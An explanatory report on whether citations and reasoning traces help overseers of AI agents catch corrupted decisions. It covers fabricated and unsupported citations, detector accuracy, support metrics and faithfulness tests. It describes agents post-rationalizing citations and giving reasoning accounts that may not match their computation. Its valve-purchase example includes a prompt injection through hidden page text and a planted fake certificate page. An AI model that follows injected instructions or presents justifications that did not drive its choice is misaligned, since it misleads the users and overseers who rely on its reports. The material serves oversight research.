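# Whether citations in AI agents' reasoning help overseers detect corrupted decisions

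## Citations, reasoning traces and corrupted decisions

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by searching, reading and using tools. Most agents run on a large language model, a program trained to continue text. People use agents to compare products, write software and answer research questions. An agent usually returns a decision, a written account of the steps behind it (the reasoning trace), and citations, which are markers that tie a claim to a source such as a web page, a passage in a document or the output of a tool. An overseer, which may be a person or another AI system, must then accept or reject the decision.

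Citations and reasoning traces are supposed to show overseers where a claim comes from, so that they can check it and might catch a decision that an error or an outsider has corrupted. But an overseer may also accept a decision just because its many source links make it look well researched. Whether citations help overseers matters more as people delegate more. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes users who move from making each decision to supervising long runs of work, with limited attention for evidence scattered across messages, tool results and files. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) has warned that putting a human at the end of such a process does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

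### What an agent returns

A language model on its own answers from information stored in its parameters during training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also gives it documents to draw on. In the design introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), a retriever ranks passages against the question, and a generator then produces each piece of text from the question, a retrieved passage and the text so far. Tool use lets a model retrieve information repeatedly. The model writes a request, such as a search query, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another request or stops. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce a research agent to three tools: search, fetch and stop. A search returns titles, addresses and snippets,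 and a fetch returns the text of a page. The fetched pages collect in an evidence pool, from which the agent writes its report.

Research agents differ in speed and citation style, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that they are converging on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. Because of the updating step, what an agent reads early shapes what it searches for next, so a single page can steer the rest of the inquiry. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) singles out planning as a stage at risk for this reason.

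Answers with citations have a fairly standard form. Google documents a Gemini reply that contains a short summary of the model's thoughts, the search queries, a search result, and an answer with annotations that each link a stretch of text to a web address. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a citation contains the address, the title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. This is about one sentence, so it omits an exception that appears two paragraphs later in the source. Developers can also supply their own documents, and Anthropic explains that the citation then contains whatever source and title the developer provided.

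Software records the queries and results as they happen, but the model writes the reasoning trace. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "procedural trace" for a model's claim that it broke down the task, cross-checked sources and verified its recommendation. The paper stresses that such an account is a presentational device and may not match what the model computed. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a full log of actions shows which queries ran and which papers came back, but not why the agent took a given result to support a given conclusion.

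### One purchase, corrupted four ways

Suppose a factory needs pressure valves that are safe at 16 bar, and the buyer asks an agent to choose among five suppliers it can find on the web. The agent recommends one. Its trace describes a comparison of price, delivery and certification, and cites a safety certificate on a testing laboratory's website, according to which the supplier's valves passed at 16 bar. If the decision is sound, the certificate is real, the test took place, and the supplier is the best of the five for what the buyer asked. If the decision is corrupted, at least one of these things is false, but the buyer sees the same recommendation with the same kind of citation.

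The model cited a certificate that does not exist and made up a plausible reference number and address for it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note that models without retrieval commonly generate broken links and invent titles and authors, which they consider relatively easy to spot.

In the case of a misread certificate, the document exists but covers a different valve or the wrong pressure (10 bar). This can happen without any tampering. Yu and colleagues list several ordinary habits of agents that would produce the error: relying on a search snippet without opening the page, favoring the most prominent source when sources conflict, and filling a gap in a report from the model's own parameters because the format requires an entry there.

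*The injected instruction.* The certificate is genuine and gives 16 bar, but the supplier's product page also contains text, invisible to a human visitor, that tells AI systems to rank this supplier above all others. The agent complies, passes over a better offer, and cites the certificate as its reason. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an apartment listing gets an agent to recommend it whatever the user's stated preferences. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work. A language model only predicts the next token, or piece of text, from everything in front of it, and does not keep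 commands apart from data as a database engine can. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness.

In the planted-page case, the agent accurately cites a page that gives 16 bar, but the supplier published the page itself and made it look like a laboratory's register. The valves never passed a test. The page contains no hidden command, so a filter that looks for commands won't catch it. Luo and colleagues rank attackers by what they can do, from publishing their own pages, to editing busy third-party pages such as forum threads and encyclopedia entries, to controlling slots in the search results. Planting a page requires only the first ability. A research agent is useful because it reads pages its user would never read, but this also lets anyone who can get a page into its results sway the report.

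Luo and colleagues also include fabricated references in their scheme, at level zero, where there is no attacker, because they consider the harm the same. This is right from the buyer's point of view, since a factory that installs an untested valve is no safer if the error was honest.

### Six premises

Why should the certificate help the buyer at all? Spelled out, the argument for citations has six premises:

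1. Existence: the cited source exists.
2. Support: the source, read on its own, backs the claim.
3. Faithfulness: the source contributed causally to the decision.
4. Soundness: what the source contains is true, and nobody made it in order to mislead.
5. Checking: the overseer opens the source and reads it.
6. Ability to tell: an overseer who checks can distinguish a good case from a bad one.

If all six hold, the overseer will tend to reject corrupted decisions and accept sound ones. The first four concern the agent and its sources, and the corrupted purchases differ in which of these four they violate.

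| | Exists | Supports the claim | Drove the choice | Is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing certificate | no | no | no | no |
| Misread certificate | yes | no | perhaps | yes |
| Injected instruction | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Planted page | yes | yes | yes | no |

Support and faithfulness are the easiest pair to confuse. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers Berlin from memory, then looks for a document that names Berlin as the capital and cites it. They call this post-rationalization, and the output is identical to that of a model that learned the answer from the document. Because the causal condition can fail even when everything on the page looks right, premise 3 uses "faithfulness"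 in a narrow sense, for that condition alone. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) concludes that nobody can establish faithfulness from a model's inputs and outputs alone.

Faithfulness, meaning whether the model actually relied on the document it cites, seems to matter little for a single fact that the reader can check. If a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and the cited document confirms it, the reader loses nothing even if the model never used the document. Faithfulness matters more where documents are hard to judge, as in law or medicine, and a reader wants to know whether the model really worked from them. It also matters when the model chooses among options, because an accurate citation may not explain the choice. A genuine certificate is a reason to consider a supplier, but not to prefer it to four others whose certificates are just as good. If a hidden instruction determined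 the choice, the certificate is still genuine, and a buyer who checks it carefully becomes more confident in a bad purchase.

Existence and support are easier to check, and proposals for auditing agents concentrate on them. Rasheed and colleagues define provenance coverage as the share of claims that an auditor can fully trace to sources, and provenance soundness as the share of claim-and-source pairs in which the source entails the claim. Both measures are useful, since an earlier audit of generative search engines, cited by Luo and colleagues, found that about half the sentences lacked full support from their citations. But soundness in this sense tests premise 2 but not premise 4, so the planted page would pass because it entails the claim.

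The last two premises concern the overseer. Rasheed and colleagues count research as auditable only if verifying it takes far less effort than producing it, and the effort of verification varies widely across the four purchases. The buyer may discover the missing certificate with one click. Catching the misread certificate takes a few minutes with the document and enough knowledge to notice that the valve is the wrong model. To detect the planted page, the buyer must look beyond the citation, for example by asking an accreditation body whether the laboratory exists. Studying the certificate will not reveal the injected instruction, because the fault lies in a page the agent did not cite and in the offers it turned down. In a long report, the bad claim may also sit among dozens of correct citations, which Luo and colleagues expect to make it harder to notice.

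### Trust, reliance and detection

Studies of whether citations work measure at least three outcomes and often conflate them. Reported trust is how much overseers say they trust the system, usually on a rating scale. Reliance is how they act on its output, for instance how often they accept its recommendations. Detection is whether they reject the corrupted decisions and accept the sound ones. Google lists building user trust among the benefits of showing sources, and citations may well do that, but this claim concerns only reported trust.

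Trust and reliance can differ, since a buyer with a deadline may rate an agent poorly and still sign everything it recommends. Reliance also doesn't show how many corrupted recommendations the buyer catches. Suppose a buyer reviews 100 recommendations, 10 of them corrupted, and rejects 20, of which 8 are corrupted and 12 sound. When the agent starts adding citations, the buyer rejects only 5. Reliance rises from 80% to 95% whichever 5 these are. If all 5 are corrupted, the buyer now accepts the 12 sound purchases but misses 3 more corrupted ones. If all 5 are sound, the buyer catches no corrupted purchases.

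Researchers use "overreliance" for accepting an AI system's wrong output, and "automation bias" for the tendency to follow an automated system and neglect evidence against it. Accuracy, the other common measure, is also not enough to show whether overseers detect corrupted decisions. If 10 of 100 purchases should be rejected, a buyer who approves all 100 without reading them is right 90 times but catches none of the bad ones.

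### Measuring detection

Signal detection theory offers a way out, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it for people who oversee AI. It starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of corrupted decisions that the overseer rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that the overseer wrongly rejects. From these come two measures:

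d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z of 50% is 0 and z of 84% is about 1. The formulas assume that every decision seems more or less suspicious to the overseer. Suspicion ratings for sound decisions form one bell curve, and those for corrupted decisions form another of the same width, centered at a higher level. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the overseer cannot tell sound decisions from corrupted ones. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which the overseer starts to reject decisions, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means the overseer is inclined to reject.

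Take two buyers, Ines and Karl, who review the agent's recommendations.

| | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 80% | 20% | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Karl | 95% | 49% | 1.64 | −0.03 | 1.67 | −0.81 |

Karl and Ines both have a d' of about 1.7, so they are about equally good at telling corrupted decisions from sound ones. Karl's hit rate is much higher because he is quicker to reject decisions of both kinds, and Ines could match his results by doing the same. A study that published only hit rates would wrongly suggest that he is the better judge. If a new display of citations had changed Ines's figures to Karl's, it would have made her reject more decisions without improving her ability to tell which were corrupted.

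Being more suspicious may still be worthwhile. Suppose 20 purchases in 1,000 are corrupted. Karl catches 19 of them and rejects 480 sound purchases, while Ines catches 16 and rejects 196. Karl therefore makes three more catches and raises 284 more false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for setting the threshold. The overseer should reject a decision once the evidence is β times as likely to come from a corrupted decision as from a sound one. Here β is the odds that a decision is sound, multiplied by what is at stake in judging a sound decision and divided by what is at stake in judging a corrupted one. With odds of 49 to 1, Ines's neutral threshold (β = 1) is best if a corrupted purchase matters 49 times as much as a sound one, and Karl's is best if it matters about 190 times as much. Karl could be right about a valve that may burst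 next to someone, but that would be because of the stakes and would not show any skill in reading certificates.

In a small experiment, an overseer might catch all 10 corrupted decisions. That is a hit rate of 100%, and the z-score of 100% is infinite. Researchers usually correct for this by adding one half to the number of hits and one to the number of cases, which gives 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. They correct the false-alarm rate in the same way.

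*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that accuracy and sensitivity (d') can miss a change in how people make decisions. In the experiment, 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, either alone or with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion, which reflects how much evidence people required before declaring a theme present, did. A bare recommendation lowered it by 0.19 on the c scale, and a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues lowered it by 0.34. People who could explore the evidence without any recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as those who worked alone, though they took 48.5 seconds per judgment, compared with 28.9 for those given the bare recommendation. Knowledge of the task improved d'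 but did not protect against the shift. Word puzzles are very different from safety certificates, and participants were solving the puzzle rather than auditing a cited decision, so the result is better evidence for the value of measuring the criterion than for any effect of citations.

The sign of c depends on which response a study counts as positive, so comparing studies requires checking that first. Benk and Miller count declaring a theme present as positive, so a low c in their data means requiring too little evidence before saying yes. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the positive response is accepting the system's advice, so a negative c marks a person who accepts readily. That helps when the system is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. Chen and colleagues, who apply the same measures to AI reviewers, count rejection as positive, as in the comparison of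 Ines and Karl.

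## Do the cited sources exist and support the claims?

Existence and support need separate tests, as the misread valve certificate showed, and support leaves more room for disagreement.

Language models that answer from memory have often cited sources that don't exist. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* reviews six early studies, in which ChatGPT invented 51% of 732 references. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, an experiment published in November 2025, GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references on mental health, or 20%. Retrieval prevents invented references when a system can cite only documents from a fixed collection. Commercial products search the open web, however, and a model may still write an address from memory that no search returned.

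### Links that lead nowhere

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often AI systems cite web pages that don't exist. They extracted about 23,000 links from reports that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had written for *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of 100 research tasks in English and Chinese. A program requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A dead link counted as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it didn't.

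Six of the ten systems show the range. The percentages are shares of all the links a system gave.

| System | Links | Dead | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
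| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

A report from Gemini's research agent contained 113 links on average, about 15 of which led to pages that probably never existed. Four OpenAI models, including the two in the table, gave no stale links, meaning links to pages that once existed but have since vanished. Real searches sometimes return such pages, so Rao and colleagues read their absence as a sign that these models wrote addresses without retrieving them, though each model gave only 300 to 400 links.

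Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models that run a simple search, with pooled rates of 10.7% and 4.8%. The pooled figure for agents covers only two products, and nearly three quarters of the links in that pool come from Gemini. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than most of the simple search models. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI's product only lets the model cite pages it has visited, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

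The same team compared academic fields using a second question set, ExpertQA, which has 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Three newer models answered them, and 8.2% of the 168,021 links in their responses were dead. The share ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. For this comparison, the researchers took links from the search records in each provider's response rather than the answer's text. The differences between fields may therefore reflect how long web pages survive in each field more than how often models invent links.

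The archive is also an imperfect test of whether a page existed, because a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as hallucinated. This pushes the rate of hallucinated links up, though Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, mainly because they left out pages that block automated visitors.

Dead links are fairly easy to remove. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker called urlhealth and let them revise their answers to 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. For 10% to 20% of the links from the three larger models, the checker could not determine whether the link worked,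 usually because a site blocked it or limited its requests. When the team opened 600 such links in a real browser, 89% led to working sites.

This correction concerns only whether a link opens, so a model would pass if it replaced an invented address with that of any live page on the same topic. In the mental health experiment, GPT-4o gave a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, for 33 of its invented references, and 21 of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated articles.

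### How 17% became 0.14%

Checking a bibliographic reference is harder than requesting a page because a program must first find the title, authors and identifier in a string of text. Mistakes at this step can look just like fabrication. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no document. He withdrew the figure ten months later, and *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) explains what went wrong.

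His first program read the references from PDF files. Extracting text from a PDF often drops spaces, so some identifiers were joined to the text that followed, and the program looked up an identifier ending in "URLhttps". When the lookup failed, the program recorded the source as invented. It also treated fragments of tables and captions as references, and it extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers.

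For the second audit, İlter read the references from the authors' source files. He separated references he had searched for and not found from those he could not check, and he reviewed 326 doubtful cases by hand. He found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the first audit's program had flagged, and that audit's headline figure was more than 100 times too high.

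Nine of the 13 fabrications were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cites the real paper Self-Refine with its correct preprint identifier but invented authors and a longer title. Anyone who follows the identifier finds a paper on the right subject. An automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine, partly because some altered titles no longer led to the real work. Eleven of the 13 fabrications came from two papers, so the average is a poor guide to any single reference list.

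The new figure also has weaknesses. An AI assistant prepared the verdicts and İlter reviewed them, but no second person checked them independently. The 50 papers all come from one subfield. Four references remained unresolved, but even if all four were fabricated, the rate would be only 0.19%.

### The estimate of 146,932

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, dealt with detector errors differently. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Their program searched for each title in two large bibliographic databases, used a language model to set aside news articles and other non-academic sources, and looked up what was left on Google Scholar. Some real references always failed to match, because of misread titles or obscure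 journals. The team therefore measured how much the share of unmatched references had risen since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and attributed the increase to language models, without labeling individual references as fabricated.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Multiplying rates like these by the number of references gives 146,932 fabricated citations for 2025. The data stop in August, so the figures for the last months of the year come from an exponential curve fitted to the earlier months.

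Subtracting a baseline works only if ordinary matching errors did not also become more common after 2022. Zhao and colleagues compared references to the same journals over time, which removes one possible source of drift. According to their *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, students also searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and the share they judged fabricated agreed with the statistical estimate. Other choices make the estimate too low, because the program skipped the 18% of references that had no title and accepted any reference whose title roughly matched a real one, even if its authors were invented.

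A second large audit, published in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, found a much lower rate in the same archive, PubMed Central. Badalova and Mayr (2026) compare the two audits in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. Topaz's team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. In 2025, about one paper in 458 contained at least one. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a rate of one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026. Zhao and colleagues' rate for August 2025 works out at about one fabricated reference for every seven papers.

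Different definitions probably explain much of this gap. Topaz's team verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so their count excludes any invented reference without one. They counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier belonged to something else and its title appeared in no major database. Both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024, but a figure such as 146,932 means little without the rule used to count it. Neither audit proves that a language model wrote any particular reference, since paper mills and deliberate fraud also produce fabrications.

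Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 preprints with unmatched references into journals. About 85% of the fabricated references survived editing and peer review. Reviewers were not asked to audit reference lists, and fabrications are usually scattered. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted 275 affected papers at computational linguistics conferences in 2025, up from 20 the year before, and most contained only a few fabrications. Still, many expert readers missed an error that a search could have exposed.

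The fabricated references are also starting to appear in the tools used to detect them. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. They accepted such an entry only if it had at least three mentions, so that a single fabricated reference would not count as evidence that the paper exists.

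### Detectors and false alarms

An overseer could use software to check whether cited sources exist. Here, the hit rate is the share of faulty references that the software flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good references that it flags. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand, 33 of them faulty. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test in *CiteAudit*. One part contains 3,586 real references and 2,500 that they corrupted by changing a title, author, venue, year or identifier. The other contains 2,889 good and 467 faulty references from actual manuscripts. The d' values in the table are calculated from the published counts.

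| Detector | Test | Hits | False alarms | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% | 1.9 |
| Hallucinator | Badalova and Mayr | 88% | 39% | 1.4 |
| HalRef | Badalova and Mayr | 73% | 75% | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | CiteAudit, corrupted on purpose | 91% | 0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | CiteAudit, from manuscripts | 78% | 48% | 0.8 |
| GPTZero | CiteAudit, corrupted on purpose | 72% | 17% | 1.5 |
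| GPTZero | CiteAudit, from manuscripts | 72% | 47% | 0.7 |
| CiteAudit's own system | CiteAudit, corrupted on purpose | 97% | 4% | 3.7 |
| CiteAudit's own system | CiteAudit, from manuscripts | 95% | 5% | 3.3 |

HalRef flagged good references as often as faulty ones, possibly because it was designed for one conference's paper format. RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but also flagged half of the good ones. In the first part of CiteAudit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 99% of the corrupted references but also 94% of the real ones.

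Shi and colleagues argue that their artificial errors resemble natural ones, because GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 72% of each. But that comparison leaves out correct references, and GPTZero's false-alarm rate on those rose from 17% to 47% when they came from real manuscripts, where formats vary and details are missing. GPT-5.2's rose from zero to 48%. Scores on clean test data therefore poorly predict how a detector will do in practice. CiteAudit's own system held up best. It extracts each reference's fields, searches the web, consults scholarly databases if the web is inconclusive, and compares each field with what it found. However, it labels a reference "fake" even if the paper is real and only one author is wrong.

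Such a detector is more useful when fabrication is more common. If CiteAudit's system performed as it did on real manuscripts and checked 10,000 references, of which 14 were fabricated, as in İlter's survey papers, it would catch about 13 of them and flag about 515 good references, so nearly all its flags would be wrong. If 13% of the references were fabricated, the rate of hallucinated links for Gemini's research agent, about three quarters of its flags would be right. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) is a real example of the case where fabrication is rare. Its checks flagged 464 references in computing education papers as suspicious, and manual verification confirmed 30 as fabricated.

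### Measuring support

After finding a source, a checker must decide whether it supports the claim. The usual definition of support comes from Hannah Rashkin and colleagues, who introduced the term "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) in 2023. A statement is attributable to a source if someone who reads both would agree that "According to this source, [statement]." The reader must first be able to understand the statement by itself, with its pronouns and dates filled in. Rashkin's scheme had a category for sources that raters could not open, but Rao and colleagues note that it treated this as a rare exception.

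Two measures apply this test to a whole report:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Suppose an agent writes five statements about a valve supplier and attaches eight citations.

| Statement | Citations | Citations that support it | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
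| The supplier makes valves in Lyon | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Delivery takes three weeks | 1 | 1 | yes |
| The valve has a two-year warranty | 2 | 2 | yes |
| The valve passed tests at 16 bar and at −20 °C | 2 | 1 | no |
| Its price is the lowest of the five | 1 | 0 | no |

Three of the five statements have full support, so recall is 60%. Six of the eight citations support their statement, so precision is 75%. One of the six supports only half of its statement, on the test at 16 bar, but this count includes partial support. A stricter evaluator would reject that citation and report 62.5% precision.

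An agent could raise precision to 100% by deleting the two useless citations, and recall would stay at 60%. Neither measure gives more weight to the statements that matter most. The unsupported claim about price may well have decided the purchase, but it counts no more than the claim about the factory's location.

In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in these generative search engines' answers. The answers still averaged 4.5 out of 5 for how useful they seemed, so readers could not have told from their general impression which sentences to rely on. On ALCE, a 2023 test of answers with citations, even the best models lacked full support half the time on one set of questions.

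### Scores of deep research agents

*DeepResearch Bench* also scores citations. It measures citation accuracy, the percentage of citations that support their statement, and effective citations, which Yu and colleagues define as the average number of supporting citations per task. Perplexity Deep Research scored 90.2% with 31 effective citations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research scored 81.4% with 111. On average, a Gemini report therefore had more than three times as many supporting citations as a Perplexity report, but it also had roughly 25 that did not support their statement, compared with three or four for Perplexity.

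Both figures cover only statements that have a citation, so they are close to precision. Rao and colleagues add that such scores are too high if the evaluators assume that every cited page exists. If the 81.4% covers only links that are not hallucinated, and 13.3% of Gemini's links are hallucinated, then about 71% of all its citations link to a page that exists and supports the claim.

*DREAM* (2026) shows how much a precision score can leave out. It gave all three open-source research agents it tested very low marks for citation integrity, mainly because they rarely tied a claim to any source. Smolagents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 4.8 out of 100, and Tongyi Deep Research scored 1.0. Yet Smolagents had the best scores of the three for factuality, writing, coverage and reasoning, so a reader would find its reports informative but have almost no way to check them.

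Systems also score well below perfect on citation quality in other benchmarks. On DRACO, a set of research tasks from February 2026, the best system scored 65% for citation quality, and systems did worst on citation quality and factual accuracy. DeepTRACE, which Rasheed and colleagues cite, found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% on questions that invite debate. Agents also tended to give one-sided and overconfident answers to these questions.

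These figures do not form a trend from 90% down to 65%. *DRBench Pro* (2026) warns that comparisons between benchmarks must allow for differences in settings, model versions and metric definitions. The figures also go out of date quickly. *DeepResearch Bench* tested agents from the first half of 2025, and *DREAM* tested agents from around the start of 2026. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so current products may do better on both precision and recall.

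Rasheed and colleagues offer a reason why unsupported citations may persist in better models. A retriever typically turns texts into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the query, which finds passages on the same topic. A search for evidence that a treatment relieves a symptom returns papers that mention both, including papers that found no effect. In one case they describe, the chemistry agent ChemCrow planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that looked relevant but had used other catalysts or starting materials. A model that reads retrieved passages carefully can still discard those that don't fit, so later steps may correct this weakness in the search.

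Zhao and colleagues think that real sources that don't support the claim are more common than invented ones and harder to detect. The figures for research agents fit this view. Gemini's agent had the highest rate of hallucinated links, at 13%, while even the best system on DRACO fell 35 points short of full marks for citation quality.

### Automatic support checks

People cannot read every page behind a report with 100 links, so most of these benchmarks depend on software. A support checker first splits the report into statements and pairs each with its citations. It then fetches the cited page and selects a passage. Finally, a model judges whether the passage (the premise) entails the statement (the hypothesis), meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must accept the statement. Older checkers use a small model trained only for this task, and newer ones use a general language model.

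Each step can go wrong. If the splitting step misses a statement, that statement drops out of the score, much as 16 papers dropped out of İlter's first audit. The page may have changed since the agent read it. If the selected passage says that a valve passed at 16 bar and a later paragraph limits this to water at room temperature, the checker marks the claim as entailed when a careful reader would not. The checker can also reject good citations, such as when the support depends on a table, a simple calculation or two sources read together. The claim "Its price is the lowest of the five" depends on five price lists, and no single one entails it.

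According to Rao and colleagues, scores from one such checker, AutoAIS, had a correlation of only 0.22 with human ratings, while those from CiteEval, a newer method, reached 0.73. Part of the gap arises because CiteEval also assesses whether a citation is redundant, whether the source is credible and whether evidence is missing, which a pure entailment check does not. *DeepResearch Bench* uses a general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, both to extract the statements and to judge whether the sources support them. This is cheap enough for thousands of citations, but the model comes from the same family as one of the agents it grades, and related models may misread a page in the same way.

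Even a fairly good checker can distort a score. SemanticCite, a system that classifies how well a source supports a claim, is right 84% of the time. Suppose a checker is that accurate on good and bad citations alike, and 90 of an agent's 100 citations are good. It passes about 77 citations, including about 2 bad ones, so the agent scores 77% instead of 90%. It flags the other 23 for the overseer, but only 8 of those are bad. The flags would still help, because the overseer could find 8 of the 10 bad citations by reading 23 sources instead of 100. But an overseer who finds that two flags in three are false may stop looking at them.

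### Support without truth

A statement can be false even when its cited source exists and supports it, because the source itself may be wrong. The developers of GopherCite, an early model trained to answer with verbatim quotations, warned in 2022 that a claim with supporting evidence is not always true. In 2023, Bernd Bohnet and colleagues tested several question-answering systems and found a correlation of only 0.45 between whether an answer was correct and whether its cited source supported it.

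The tests also don't show that the agent used the source, since a citation added to justify a decision already made passes as easily as any other. A planted certificate may even score higher on entailment than a genuine one full of conditions and exceptions, because whoever writes it can match the claim exactly.

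## Did the cited source and the stated reasoning drive the decision?

Anyone who has the claim and the cited page can judge whether the page supports the claim. Faithfulness is harder to judge because it is a causal property. It depends on what the model would have written if the page had been different or missing, and the valve buyer sees only what the model did write. For example, the model that recalled Berlin from memory and then cited a page that supported that answer would have given the same answer without the page.

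Wallat and colleagues derive two testable conditions from this definition. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its answer or reach the same answer another way, for instance from a different document or from memory. If someone adds irrelevant material to the input and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. Both conditions are necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, so experiments based on them can identify unfaithful citations but cannot prove that a citation is faithful.

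### The planting probe

To test the condition about irrelevant material, Wallat and colleagues devised what later work calls the planting probe. The model answers a question from a few retrieved passages and cites them. The researchers then append some words from the answer to a passage the model did not cite for that claim, and run the model again. The passage that supports the claim is still in the input, so a model that chooses citations by meaning should not change its citation. If the citation moves to the edited passage, the model probably picked it because the words matched.

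In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. When they ran the model again, it gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

The original 2024 experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. Wallat and colleagues planted short phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", in passages and reran the model. The model cited the altered passage for the planted statement in 57% of cases when the passage was on topic but uncited, 55% when the answer already cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random passage. These figures exclude the roughly one-third of reruns in which the model did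 not repeat the original statement.

They also lack a baseline, because the model might have cited some of those passages without any planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore repeated the experiment with a control:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. It received five fixed passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, the researchers took the four consecutive words with the most letters and inserted them into another passage. They counted a hit only if the model's new answer cited the edited passage for the matching sentence.

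How much the control matters depends on where the four words are planted. If they are planted in an on-topic passage that the model had not cited, removing them restores the original input exactly. The model always picks its most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer, and the baseline citation rate is zero. If the words are planted in a passage borrowed from another question, the baseline has to be measured. Khan and Bhuyan found that the model cited such a passage without the planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

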